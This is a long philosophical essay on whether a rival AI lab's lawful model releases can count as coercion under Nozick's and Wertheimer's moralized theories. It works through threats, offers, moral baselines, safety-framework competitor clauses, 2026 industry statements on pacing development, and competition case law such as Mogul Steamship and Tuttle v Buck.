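# Whether a Rival's Lawful AI Development Can Be a Wrongful Threat Under Moralized Theories of Coercion

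## What coercion is and what makes a theory of it moralized

Coercion means getting someone to do something, or keeping them from doing it, by force or threats. It matters in law and morals because of its consequences. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the two main ones: coerced consent is invalid, and a person who damages someone's property under coercion normally deserves less blame, or none. Philosophers disagree about when those consequences follow. Some think that facts about pressure, power and alternatives settle whether one party coerced another. Others hold a moralized theory, which requires answering a moral question first, usually whether the party applying the pressure acted wrongfully. The two camps can disagree whenever someone does something questionable and says that another party's legal conduct left them no choice.

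AI developers sometimes say that a competitor forced them to act as they did. Suppose Lab A lawfully trains and releases a model stronger than anything on the market. Lab B has a rival model nearly ready and had planned to spend six months testing it for dangerous behavior. When A's model comes out, B cuts the test to six weeks and releases its own, and B's managers say that A forced them to. A has taken an ordinary step in frontier scaling, which means training and deploying AI models more capable than existing ones, chiefly by using more computing power, data and research. Whether B's managers are right depends on what coercion is and on facts that the example leaves open, such as what A said to B and what would have happened to B if it had kept to six months.

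### Threats, offers and baselines

Most theories of coercion written since the 1970s start from a proposal, in which one party communicates, explicitly or implicitly, that it will do something if another party does or does not act in a certain way. A threat is a proposal that would leave its recipient worse off than the baseline if refused. An offer would leave its recipient no worse off than the baseline if refused, and better off in some respect if accepted. The baseline is the situation with which the proposal is compared, and nearly all the difficulty lies in specifying it.

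Wording alone cannot separate threats from offers, because both have the same logical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* illustrates this with "Your money or your life", which could come from a robber in an alley or from a company selling a drug that the buyer needs to survive. To tell threats from offers, the entry splits the proposal into two halves and compares the half the recipient likes less with a baseline, which in these examples is what normally happens. A robber's victim likes less the half in which she keeps her valuables and he hurts her. People normally keep their valuables and walk home unhurt, so the robber would leave her worse off than normal, and he is making a threat. A travel agent's customer likes less the half in which she pays nothing and gets no holiday. Going without a free holiday is normal, so the travel agent is making an offer.

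"Normal" in that comparison can mean either the predictive baseline, which is the situation the recipient would be in if events took their expected course, or the moral baseline, which is the situation the recipient would be in if the proposer did what morality requires. The two coincide in the robber's case, because we expect strangers not to shoot us and morality also requires that they don't, but they can differ in other cases.

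### Nozick's conditions and the slave case

The American philosopher Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate in a 1969 essay called "Coercion". He began with a definition by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and repaired it case by case. An ethics course handout, *Coercion* (2026), lays out the result. In slightly simplified form, a person P coerces a person Q into not doing some act X if and only if:

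1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does X, and knows that he is threatening this.
2. The threatened consequence makes X a substantially less eligible course of conduct for Q.
3. Part of P's reason for deciding on that consequence is that it makes X worse for Q.
4. Q does not do X.
5. Part of Q's reason for not doing X is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has made the threat.
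7. Q would be worse off having done X and met with the consequence.

Several of these conditions are there to handle particular cases. The third replaces a simpler requirement that P must want Q to comply. The handout explains the change with the example of a robber who has bet a friend that his victim will refuse. He hopes she will keep her money so that he wins the bet, but if she hands it over he has still coerced her. The fifth excludes cases where Q never feared the threat and went along only to avoid upsetting P. The sixth excludes cases where Q misunderstands the threat. Suppose P shouts "One more step and you're dead", meaning that he will shoot, and Q stops because she thinks he is warning her about a loose rock overhead. P has not coerced her. The seventh excludes one of Nozick's own cases, in which a listener says he will switch off his hearing aid if the speaker says another word.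 The speaker may well fall silent, but continuing would not have hurt him.

Nozick's list leaves out physical force. A guard who drags a prisoner across a yard does not coerce him in this sense, because the prisoner makes no choice. The list also leaves out failed attempts, because the fourth condition requires that Q give in. Both restrictions have critics. Neither excludes Lab B's case, since its managers did choose and did give up their longer test. The first and third conditions are harder for the case to meet, because a company may release a stronger model without telling its rival anything, and for reasons unrelated to how long the rival tests.

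The list also depends on the notion of a threat, which Nozick explained by comparing the consequence with the normal or expected course of events. He saw that "normal or expected" was ambiguous and illustrated this with a case. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave has done. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave now does a certain thing. On the predictive baseline this is an offer, because a slave who refuses gets the beating he was going to get anyway. On the moral baseline it is a threat, because morality forbids the owner to beat him or own him. Most readers feel sure that the slave is acting under a threat.

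Nozick's solution was that when the two baselines diverge, we should use the course of events that the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the owner's proposal is a threat. This rule gets the case right, but it is odd. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge, and proposed that they should govern every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's proposal a power company that cuts off people who do not pay would be coercing them. If preference is too loose a guide, one can use the moral baseline in every case instead, which is roughly what moralized theories do. The *Coercion* handout, however, describes the intuition behind the moral baseline as weak, and prefers to say that the owner makes an immoral offer, measured against a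 morally neutral baseline.

### Wertheimer's two conditions

Alan Wertheimer, a political philosopher at the University of Vermont, stated the moralized view most fully in his book *Coercion* (1987). He examined American law on contracts, crimes, torts, plea bargains and consent to medical procedures, and argued that the same two-part test underlies all of it. The proposal condition is that the proposal is wrongful, which usually means that the proposer would leave the recipient below the moral baseline, most often by violating the recipient's rights. The choice condition is that the proposal leaves the recipient no reasonable alternative to complying. John Lawrence Hill, a law professor who criticized the theory in the Denver University Law Review's *Symposium on Coercion* (1997), stresses that in Wertheimer's theory each condition is necessary for coercion and the two together are sufficient.

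A robbery shows how the conditions work. A robber points a gun at a pedestrian and demands her wallet. She must hand it over or die, and nobody thinks she ought to die for a wallet, so the choice condition holds. Morality requires the robber to leave her with both her wallet and her life, and he threatens to make her far worse off than that if she refuses, so the proposal condition holds too. He therefore coerces her, which means she is entitled to get the wallet back and he cannot claim that she gave it to him.

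The surgeon has a patient who will die unless someone amputates her leg, and he will operate only for a fair fee. The patient's alternatives are about as bad as the pedestrian's, and she too has no reasonable choice but to agree. But if she refuses, the surgeon merely leaves her with the disease she already had, which is no worse than morality requires of him so long as he doesn't owe her a free operation. The proposal condition is therefore not met, so he does not coerce her, her consent to the operation is valid, and she owes him the fee. Wertheimer used this case in his remarks for the Denver University Law Review symposium, alongside the case of a man who threatens to break a shop's windows unless the owner hires him to collect the garbage. In both cases, he thought, the person receiving the proposal may have no other rational choice.

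The proviso about a free operation can determine whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. The same issue arises if, instead of a surgeon, a passer-by finds someone drowning and proposes to pull him out for $10,000. The proposal leaves the drowning man no worse off than he was a minute earlier. But if the passer-by has a duty to rescue him for free, refusing to do so without payment leaves the man below his moral baseline, and on this test the proposal is a threat. If there is no such duty, it is an offer, though perhaps a greedy one. The theory is moralized because its verdict depends on what strangers owe each other, so two people who agree about the danger and the price can still disagree about whether the proposal is coercive.

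Wertheimer thought baselines other than the moral one could also be useful. Another handout from the same course, *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), lists three tests from his book: a statistical test, which gives the predictive baseline; a moral test; and a "phenomenological" test, which goes by how the recipient experiences the proposal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought the choice among baselines depends on what is at issue in a particular claim. When the claim is that coercion makes an agreement invalid or shifts the blame, his two conditions require the moral baseline.

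By 1987, Wertheimer had moralized both halves of his theory, including the choice condition, which he had earlier treated as factual. *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness* (1983) described an "empirical test" of how much pressure someone is under and a separate "moral test" of whether the pressure is legitimate. According to Kiener, the later choice condition depends on whether the victim is morally entitled to give in. Someone who will lose an arm unless he damages a car may be entitled to damage it, but someone whose flowers will be trampled unless he kills a person is certainly not entitled to kill. So what counts as a reasonable alternative depends on what the threatened party would have to do to escape, as well as on how bad the threatened harm is. For example, the threat of a beating might leave a person no choice but to sign a contract and still not excuse a murder.

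Hill calls a theory of this kind "radically" moralized to distinguish it from partly moralized ones. On the traditional view, which he traces to Aristotle and which judges still often cite, coercion overcomes the victim's will. Partly moralized theories keep some of that psychology and add a standard of fairness. The criminal law scholar Joshua Dressler, for instance, would excuse a defendant when we could not fairly expect a person of "nonsaintly moral strength" to resist the threat. Wertheimer does not consider what the victim was able to resist. The pedestrian hands over her wallet deliberately, and Wertheimer thinks it is inaccurate to say that her will was overcome.

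### Why pressure alone is not enough

In *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Recruitment*, a lecture at the US National Institutes of Health, Wertheimer (2014) called the view that having no reasonable alternative is in itself coercion "attractive but mistaken". Many people hold this view. Wertheimer presented a survey of members of the ethics boards that review medical research, in which 81.6% of respondents agreed that it is coercion when payment leaves participants feeling that they have no reasonable alternative to joining a study.

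His case against it rests first on examples. A patient agrees to chemotherapy because otherwise she will die, and nobody says that her doctors coerced her. A parent takes an unpleasant job to feed a family. A soldier surrenders because the enemy will otherwise go on trying to kill him, and Wertheimer sees nothing obviously wrong with the enemy's proposal to take him prisoner. In his 1983 paper he described a patient who sues a doctor for $1,000,000. The doctor offers $200,000 and promises a long trial if the patient refuses. The patient, afraid of losing in court, concludes that he has "no choice" and takes the money. Wertheimer argued that the agreement stands because the doctor did not wrong the patient by being ready to defend the case. A person can even have no other rational choice while doing very well. In one of the symposium cases, an Ivy League university offers a professor at a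 good state university a large salary, less teaching and her own secretary, and it might be irrational for her to say no.

A proposal is also not coercive merely because it would make someone worse off than they are today. Wertheimer imagined an employer who will go out of business unless he cuts his labor costs, and who tells a worker that she can stay on at a lower salary or leave. She loses something either way, but if the employer has no obligation to keep paying her at the old rate, he does not propose to put her below her moral baseline. A commercial rival can likewise make a company poorer without necessarily wronging it.

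Kiener gives two examples of employers who threaten to fire a worker. One tells her to sleep with him or be fired, and the other tells her to do her job or be fired. Both workers stand to lose the same thing, but most of us want to say that only the first employer is coercing anyone. A theory based only on the size of the loss cannot distinguish the two cases. Defenders of non-moralized theories cite a police officer who tells a gunman, "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer seems to coerce the gunman although he does nothing wrong.

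Wertheimer's other argument concerns what people use the word "coercion" for. Consent changes what others may do. It can turn a battery into an operation, and it can create a debt. People call an agreement coerced in order to cancel that effect. They reason from a general rule (coerced agreements do not bind) and a particular claim (this agreement was coerced) to the conclusion that this agreement does not bind. The reasoning works only if "coerced" has the same meaning in both premises. Someone who defines coercion in purely factual terms, say as extreme pressure, still needs a moral argument to show that extreme pressure cancels consent. Wertheimer argued in the Denver University Law Review that we cannot avoid this moral argument, whether we build it into the definition or make it later.

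I find it useful to run Lab B through this — no, the managers' claim has exactly that shape.

 

B's managers claim that Lab A forced them into a six-week test and is therefore to blame for it. If "forced" means that B had no commercially sensible alternative, they may well have been forced, but it does not follow that the blame passes to Lab A. People accept that coercion shifts blame because they are thinking of cases like robbery, and the managers have so far described only pressure.

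They also cannot infer from the pressure on B that A acted wrongly. In the 1983 paper, Wertheimer insisted that the two tests are independent, since if a proposal were wrongful merely because it compels, the phrase "wrongful compulsion" would be redundant. B therefore needs some other reason to think that A acted wrongly.

### Wrongful and illegal

"Wrongful" is a moral term in Wertheimer's theory, so the fact that Lab A broke no law does not settle whether it acted wrongfully. He argued that even in contract law, where a threat must be wrongful to count as duress, judges have no ready-made list of wrongful acts. They look at earlier decisions and at general principles of social and political morality. Nozick's slave owner is a starker example. Slave societies commonly let owners beat the people they held, but an owner who did so still fell below the moral baseline.

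Some moralized theories go further and hold that a proposal can be wrong because it joins two things that are each permissible alone. Kiener's example is a person who threatens to report someone's crimes to the police unless the offender enrolls in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legal and usually proper, but on these theories it is wrong to use the threat of a report to get someone to enroll.

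Not every moral fault is enough to make a proposal coercive. The philosopher Michael Philips raised with Wertheimer the case of a gallery owner who holds the journals and photographs of an artist's dead grandparents and threatens to destroy them unless the artist exhibits only at his gallery for five years. Philips doubted that a judge should release the artist from the deal just because the threat was immoral. Wertheimer answered that the pressure might not have been great enough. He also accepted that a proposal must be wrongful "in particular ways", though he did not list them all. So beyond calling A reckless or greedy, Lab B has to identify a wrong of the kind that can invalidate an agreement or shift responsibility. The clearest candidate is a breach of a duty A owed to B.

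### The order of judgment

The two conditions suggest an order in which to judge B's claim. The first question is whether A made a proposal, explicit or implied. Releasing a model is not enough, because it doesn't by itself tell a rival that A will do anything if the rival acts in a certain way. If there is a proposal, the next question is whether it is wrongful, which depends on how what A said it would do compares with what A owed B. If it is wrongful, the last question is whether that wrong explains B's decision and left B no reasonable alternative. B may have cut its test because of investors or a third competitor, or it may have been able to release later or release a more limited product. If B's claim fails at any of these steps, A did not coerce B on Wertheimer's theory, however strong the market pressure was. The same facts may still count as coercion under some non-moralized theories,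 and if the verdicts differ, one has to decide which theory to use.

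## Finding the proposal: rival conduct, warnings and promises to slow down

Lab B's managers can blame Lab A for their shortened test whether or not anyone at A spoke to them. But to show coercion under Nozick's or Wertheimer's theory, they must identify something that A communicated to B and explain how it depended on what B did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Nozick adds that the recipient must find the claim credible.

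### Four versions of Lab A's conduct

In the simplest version, A releases its model without contacting B, and B's managers work out for themselves that they will now lose business if they spend six months on testing. B has not received a proposal, and neither has a shopkeeper who reasons the same way when another shop opens across the street.

*Claiming responsibility for actions under duress*, a paper on the wrongs of coercion, offers a reason why it matters that the rival has sent no message. Unlike kidnapping by force, a threat works only if the victim weighs it and decides to comply, so the person making it has to treat the victim as someone who can reason. On this view, coercion by threat depends on a relation between the two parties, and a company that simply does its own work has not entered into that relation with its rivals.

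A may also warn B. Suppose A's chief executive tells B's at a conference that A will release its model in March. The claim is credible, but it is a warning because A will release in March whether B tests for six weeks or six months. It may even help B, which would otherwise not have found out until March.

An implied threat has an unstated condition. Suppose A plans to release a model in March, and B has been urging regulators to make every developer test for six months. A's chief executive tells B's, "I'd hate to have to move our release up to January." B can infer that A will move the date if the lobbying continues, and a proposal can be implicit, so A has probably made one. Proving it is harder, because a menacing tone is not enough. B would need to show that A was reacting to the lobbying and would have kept to March if the lobbying had stopped.

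A message such as "Drop your lobbying or we release in January" would be an explicit proposal. Competitors have good reason not to send such messages, because antitrust law makes it risky for them to bargain over product release dates. Most disputes are therefore likely to be about whether a remark was a warning or an implied threat.

### The employer and the union vote

Nozick examined that boundary with the case of an employer who tells his workers, before they vote on whether to unionize, that he will close the business if the union wins. His announcement is conditional and unwelcome, and the same words could be a threat or a warning. The *Coercion* handout distinguishes four versions of the case by what the employer wants and why he speaks.

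An employer who announces that he will close if his workers unionize is making a threat in two cases. In the first, he would rather stay in business even with a union, but he commits himself to closing to deter the workers from unionizing. In the second, he does not care whether he closes, and he makes the announcement for the same reason. He is giving a warning if he truly prefers closing to running a unionized business and tells the workers only to inform them.

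In the remaining, harder version, the employer really does prefer to close and says so honestly, but he speaks up because he hopes the news will defeat the union. The handout compares him to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail, hoping that he will work harder. She did not decide to fail lazy students in order to deter this one, who would fail anyway. On Nozick's view she is warning him, because her wish to influence him explains only why she speaks. The handout notes that critics may find this distinction unstable, since she still speaks in order to change what he does.

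A good reason to look at the employer's decision to close, rather than his decision to speak, is that it determines whether the workers are better off for having heard him. If he was going to close anyway, they are better off whatever his motive, because they would otherwise have voted without knowing it. If he would rather stay open, his only reason to close is to make good on his threat, so they would have been better off if he had never made it. This reasoning assumes that he knew before he spoke whether he would close. In practice he may not know, and a public announcement may make him feel that he has to.

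The same questions apply if Lab A tells Lab B, "We will release in March unless you join us in a common six-month test." If A had already signed up customers for March and would have released then anyway if it had to compete, A is giving a warning. If A's own plans pointed to June, and it chose March so that B would regret staying out, A is making a threat. Contracts and chip orders that predate the conversation would help show which it was. I expect many real cases would resemble the disputed version, in which A has its own commercial reasons for March and also hopes that mentioning the date will persuade B to join.

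Under American labor law, too, an employer can be free to do something but not to threaten it. The US Supreme Court held in 1965 that an employer does not commit an unfair labor practice by closing his entire business, even out of hostility to a union. In 1969 it confirmed that the law protects employers' statements to workers about unions only if they contain no threat of reprisal or force and no promise of benefit. Similarly, Lab A's legal right to release a model does not by itself settle whether A may use the release as a threat.

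### Whether Lab A must be trying to influence Lab B

Under Nozick's third condition, part of A's reason for choosing the consequence must be that it makes one of B's options worse, though A need not want B to give in. Ordinary competition, even when aggressive, usually does not meet this condition.

Suppose A hears that B's model is good and brings its own release forward from May to March. A wants to take B's customers, but it isn't releasing early to make long testing unattractive to B. It would be delighted if B tested for a year. One way to check A's purpose is to ask whether A would still have wanted the March date if it had been certain that B would keep to its six-month schedule. An ordinary competitor would have wanted it at least as much.

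In a different version of the case, Lab A releases early to persuade B's board to give up on its model. Lab A sends no message, but it aims to influence B's decision. The *Coercion* handout discusses such cases as deterrence, in which someone arranges matters so that a certain action will obviously have bad consequences. People who are deterred can plausibly complain that he forced them to stop if that was his purpose, but not if he had some other reason. An intention to influence can therefore support some of the same complaints as a threat, but it does not supply the proposal that Wertheimer's theory requires. Deterrence also does not fit Lab B's case, because B's managers released their model instead of giving up on it.

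Philosophers who study coercion often assume that the coercer intends to influence someone. *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015), for example, concentrates on threats made to influence what someone does. If neither an intention nor a message were necessary, a bakery that cut its prices could coerce the bakery next door. But B's options are the same whether or not A meant to narrow them, so someone who mainly cares about B's freedom may see little reason to ask about A's motives. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* classifies theories partly by whether they focus on the coercer or the person coerced.

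Neither of Wertheimer's two conditions concerns A's motive, so B might satisfy them without proving that A was trying to change B's testing schedule. B would still have to show that A made a proposal, which is hard to do by accident. Silent scaling involves no proposal, so it is not coercion under Wertheimer's theory or Nozick's, however much B loses as a result.

A proposal can also coerce without any scaling. According to the handout, a successful bluff coerces its victim even though the bluffer could not have carried out the threat. Suppose A threatens to start an enormous training run unless B leaves a market, and B leaves because of the threat alone, not knowing that A lacks the chips. B's managers therefore cannot establish coercion by pointing to how fast A's models improved.

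### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Developers have also put conditional statements about their rivals into their safety policies. Since 2023, several companies have published frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to evaluate, monitor and control their most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these frameworks as voluntary. In 2025, several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment, and models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The frameworks differ in what they commit a company to do when risks are too high. Some include deleting a model's weights, while others go no further than pausing development.

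In the most detailed comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

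Safeguards could weaken without anyone intending it. Suppose each developer asks only how much danger its model would add to the danger from models already on the market. Lab A releases a model with thin safeguards. Lab B reasons that a model with equally thin safeguards would add little danger, so it drops some of the protections it had planned. A third company compares itself with both and does the same. Each has followed its own policy, but they end up with safeguards that none of them would have chosen at the start.

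Suppose B's framework contains a competitor clause, which allows B to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without such safeguards. Because A can read the clause, it has the form of a conditional announcement from B to A. Whether it is a threat depends on the same facts as in the employer's case. If B would relax its safeguards because they would no longer do much good, the clause is a warning. If B wrote it to discourage rivals from releasing carelessly, it is closer to a threat, although an odd one, since most of the harm would fall on the public.

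A clause like this would show that B had decided, before A did anything, to treat a rival's release as grounds for lowering its own safeguards. A could trigger the clause without communicating with B or asking it for anything, so the clause would not help B's managers show that A coerced them.

The wording of such policies matters too, because a proposal is a statement that someone will do something. Stelling and colleagues report that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they describe major steps like pausing, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. A rival can infer little from a statement that a company may consider pausing. They also found that some published commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell legitimate adaptation from backsliding because companies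 did not explain the changes. A rival deciding whether to slow down in reliance on another company's framework would have to allow for the possibility that its commitments might be weakened later.

The law gives these documents some force. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it was unclear in late 2025 what would count as a violation. If B's framework has a competitor clause that lets B weaken its safeguards once a rival has released a model without them, B may be able to do so without violating the framework.

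### What the companies said in September 2026

Developers came closer to making proposals to one another in September 2026. On September 11, Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees that the company was open to slowing AI development if other leading labs did too, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). But Altman was speaking to his own staff, and being open to a slowdown is weaker than committing to one.

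The next morning Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan for "pacing" AI. By this he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they had done so, not halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) divided the plan into three steps. Anthropic committed itself to the first, giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whether or not anyone else did the same. The second, which Anthropic could not take alone, was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was coordination between governments, which raises separate questions about states.

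The first step was therefore an unconditional commitment, which left rivals nothing to accept or refuse. The second was an invitation to coordinate. Anthropic did not say in either step that it would speed up if its rivals refused.

The leaders of other companies responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed in the right direction, although the details needed work. All three expressed agreement, but none told a competitor what he would do if that competitor slowed down or refused to. Altman also acknowledged that the shift toward safety would have a cost but said it would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*,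 2026).

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the companies had been after favorable regulation or playing election politics. His challenge exposes a weakness in conditional promises, since a company that expects its rivals to refuse can promise to slow down if they slow down too and never have to keep its word. But a company may also have an honest reason for the condition, because if it slows down alone, it falls behind its rivals, and the most capable models may arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway.

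The law can also make proposals harder to identify. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law is one obstacle, since it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and an agreement to delay new models could look like such a limit. A developer that offers to slow down if its rivals do may therefore mean that it will do so only if the authorities also allow the arrangement. A rival that does not reply may be refusing, or it may be silent on its lawyers' advice. Companies that cannot safely negotiate in private may instead make general public statements, which are harder to read as proposals to anyone in particular.

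On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined a White House accord on oversight that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for several layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, and leaves the companies to police themselves. The signatories did not agree about speed. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had argued against slowing down and urged developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

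By November, Amodei was asking for a law that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He said that Anthropic had already taken some first steps of its own. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This commitment depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, so a rival cannot meet its condition by slowing down.

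### "I will keep scaling unless you stop"

None of these executives explicitly told a rival that he would keep scaling unless the rival stopped. But a company that is willing to slow down only if others do too presumably intends to continue if they do not. Suppose Lab A tells Lab B, "I will keep scaling unless you stop."

This goes further than "I will stop if you do", which leaves open whether A will stop even if B carries on. By saying "unless", A tells B what will follow from a refusal, and whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends mainly on the recipient's position after refusing.

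If A may permissibly scale whatever B does, A's proposal is an offer. If B refuses, it faces a rival that goes on scaling, but it would face the same rival if A did everything morality requires, so refusing leaves B no worse off than its moral baseline. If B accepts, it gains relief from competition that it had no right to demand. B may resent the terms, as a patient may resent having to pay a surgeon's fee, but that does not make the offer a threat.

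If scaling is wrongful and A ought to stop regardless of what B does, then the moral baseline is one in which A has stopped. Refusing A's proposal would leave B worse off than that baseline, so the proposal is a threat. A is demanding something in return for what it ought to do anyway, like a passer-by who charges a drowning man for a rescue he is obliged to perform for free.

A's duty might also depend on what B does. Someone could think that a company must slow down when its rivals do, but need not give up its position while they race ahead. On that view, A may scale if B refuses, so refusing does not put B below the moral baseline and the proposal is not a threat. If B accepts, A must stop scaling, as it would have had to even without the proposal.

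| What morality requires of A | Where refusing leaves B | What A's proposal is |
|---|---|---|
| A may scale whatever B does | At its moral baseline | An offer |
| A may scale only if B does not stop | At its moral baseline | An offer, though A would have to stop in return anyway |
| A must stop whatever B does | Below its moral baseline | A threat |

Under the predictive baseline, if everyone expects A to keep scaling, A's proposal is an offer in all three cases because A is proposing to do something better than expected. But the same reasoning makes the slave owner's proposal an offer, which is why a moralized theory does not rely on this baseline. Expectations can also turn an ordinary change of terms into a threat. Nozick imagined a drug dealer who one day refuses to sell to a regular customer unless the customer beats someone up. He counted this as a threat because the customer expected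 to buy as usual. The *Coercion* handout questions this by comparing the dealer to a shop that suddenly raises the price of bread, which may be making its customers a bad offer but is not threatening them.

A might be permitted to scale but not to use scaling as leverage. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, an article about threats of armed force, argues that a threat must be morally assessed separately from the force threatened. If combining two permissible things can be wrong, as some theories hold, a similar objection could apply to A. The applicable row of the table therefore depends first on whether scaling is wrongful, and possibly also on whether A may link it to B's conduct.

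Even if A's proposal is a threat, B does not meet Nozick's condition that the recipient of a threat must give in to be coerced. A told B to stop, and B instead cut its test and released sooner. If B had shut down its own project to make A stop, it could say that A coerced it. To say that someone coerced it into releasing early, B needs a proposal that pushed it to do so, such as "Release by March or lose your funding." An investor might well say that, and a cloud provider might well threaten to withdraw computing power. A rival has less reason to press for an early release, since it usually gains when B is late.

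A conditional promise can also change what A owes B. If A promises to stop scaling once B stops, and B stops because of that promise, A will wrong B by carrying on, even if A was free to scale before. B would then have the kind of complaint that matters under Wertheimer's theory, a breach of a duty owed to B itself. The companies would first have to settle what B must do and what A must do in return. The day after the September statements, Berkowitz was still waiting to see whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

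## Deciding whether lawful competition can be wrongful

On Wertheimer's theory, whether "I will keep scaling unless you stop" is a threat depends on whether Lab A is free to scale. The usual view is that it is. Companies compete for customers, and a company that loses them to a better product has not been wronged.

### The liberty to compete

John Stuart Mill defended this view in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others, which makes competition a difficult case because winners harm losers. Whoever gets a post in an overcrowded profession, for example, benefits from the other applicants' wasted effort. Mill answered that harm to others is necessary to justify interference but not sufficient. He thought people in general are better off if everyone can pursue their goals even when competitors lose out, so disappointed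 competitors have no legal or moral right to be protected from such losses. He made an exception for cases where the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

If Mill was right, Lab B cannot complain merely because A's model took its customers. But his argument rests on the general interest, so it does not protect every way of doing business. He thought society could in principle regulate trade, and he accepted rules to protect workers in dangerous jobs. Someone who thinks frontier scaling endangers the public could therefore agree with Mill about job applicants and still object to what A is doing, though B's lost sales would not strengthen that objection.

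The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld gave a more exact way to describe A's position in articles from 1913 and 1917, where he separated several things that lawyers call "rights". If one person has a claim, someone else has a matching duty. A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is only the absence of a duty. If A has a liberty against B to scale, A owes B no duty to hold back, and B has no claim that A do so. This liberty does not oblige B to help A or stay out of its way.

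H. L. A. Hart later illustrated this with two people who see a ten-dollar bill lying in the road. Each may pick it up, and neither has to let the other get there first. But neither may knock the other down, because each has a claim against assault. Hart thought the morality of economic competition depended on such liberties.

Lab B, similarly, has a claim that A not steal its model or sabotage its servers, but it has no claim to keep its market share. So when A wins customers with a better model, B may be much worse off than last year without falling below its moral baseline. However, A may have given up part of its liberty against B by making B a promise, and it may owe duties to its users or to the public that it does not owe to B.

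### How judges have treated ruthless competitors

English judges drew a similar line long before Mill. In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), a man fired a gun to frighten ducks away from a pond his neighbor had built to catch them. Chief Justice Holt held that the neighbor could sue, but added that the man could lawfully have drawn the ducks to a pond of his own. He compared this to a 1410 case in which a schoolmaster had no remedy when a new school attracted his pupils.

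*Mogul Steamship v McGregor, Gow and Co* (1892) concerned the limits of lawful competition. Shipowners in the China trade had formed an association to raise their profits and had excluded the Mogul Steamship Company from it. They gave a 5% rebate to customers who shipped only with them and threatened to dismiss agents who also worked for Mogul. When Mogul sent ships to the loading port, the association sent more ships and undercut Mogul's prices.

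Mogul lost in the Court of Appeal and again in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen said that no trader may use fraud, intimidation or obstruction, or get people to break their contracts. He found that the shipowners had done none of this and had only pursued "to the bitter end a war of competition" for their own trade. Lord Justice Fry thought courts had no power to draw a line between fair and unfair competition.

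In the House of Lords, Lord Bramwell discussed an example close to Lab A's case. Two shopkeepers in a small town agree to warn a third that if he opens a shop there, they will lower their prices, and that they can afford to do so for longer than he can. This is a conditional proposal meant to keep him out, and Bramwell did not think the shopkeepers had committed any offense. He also found it strange that Mogul was complaining about practices it had once taken part in. One could object to Lab B's complaint in the same way if Lab B releases models as fast as it can whenever it is ahead.

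Competition law would now forbid an association like the one in *Mogul*. That change does not help B much, because legislators ban cartels mainly to protect customers from high prices, and Mogul's customers were paying low ones. But it shows that conduct can be lawful at one time and still be bad enough for a later legislature to prohibit.

The House of Lords went further in *Allen v Flood* (1898). A union official told an employer that his members would not work alongside certain men, and the employer stopped hiring them. Everyone worked by the day, so neither the union members nor the employer would have broken a contract. A jury found that the official had acted maliciously and that each excluded man had lost £20. The Lords held by six votes to three that he was not liable, because a bad motive could not make a lawful act unlawful. Mr Justice Cave, who advised the Lords, warned against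 confusing a right with a freedom. A man who says he has a right to fire a gun usually means only that he may fire it if he violates nobody's rights.

American judges were less willing to ignore motive. Edward Tuttle had been a barber in Howard Lake, Minnesota, for more than ten years. In *Tuttle v Buck* (1909), he alleged that a rich local banker, Cassius Buck, had set out to ruin him by spreading false reports about him, pressing his customers to leave, and setting up a rival barbershop that he let barbers use rent-free. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead, ruling only that these allegations, if true, would give Tuttle a case. It reasoned that someone who opens a business at a loss, solely to drive another person out of business and intending to close once he has succeeded, is not really competing.

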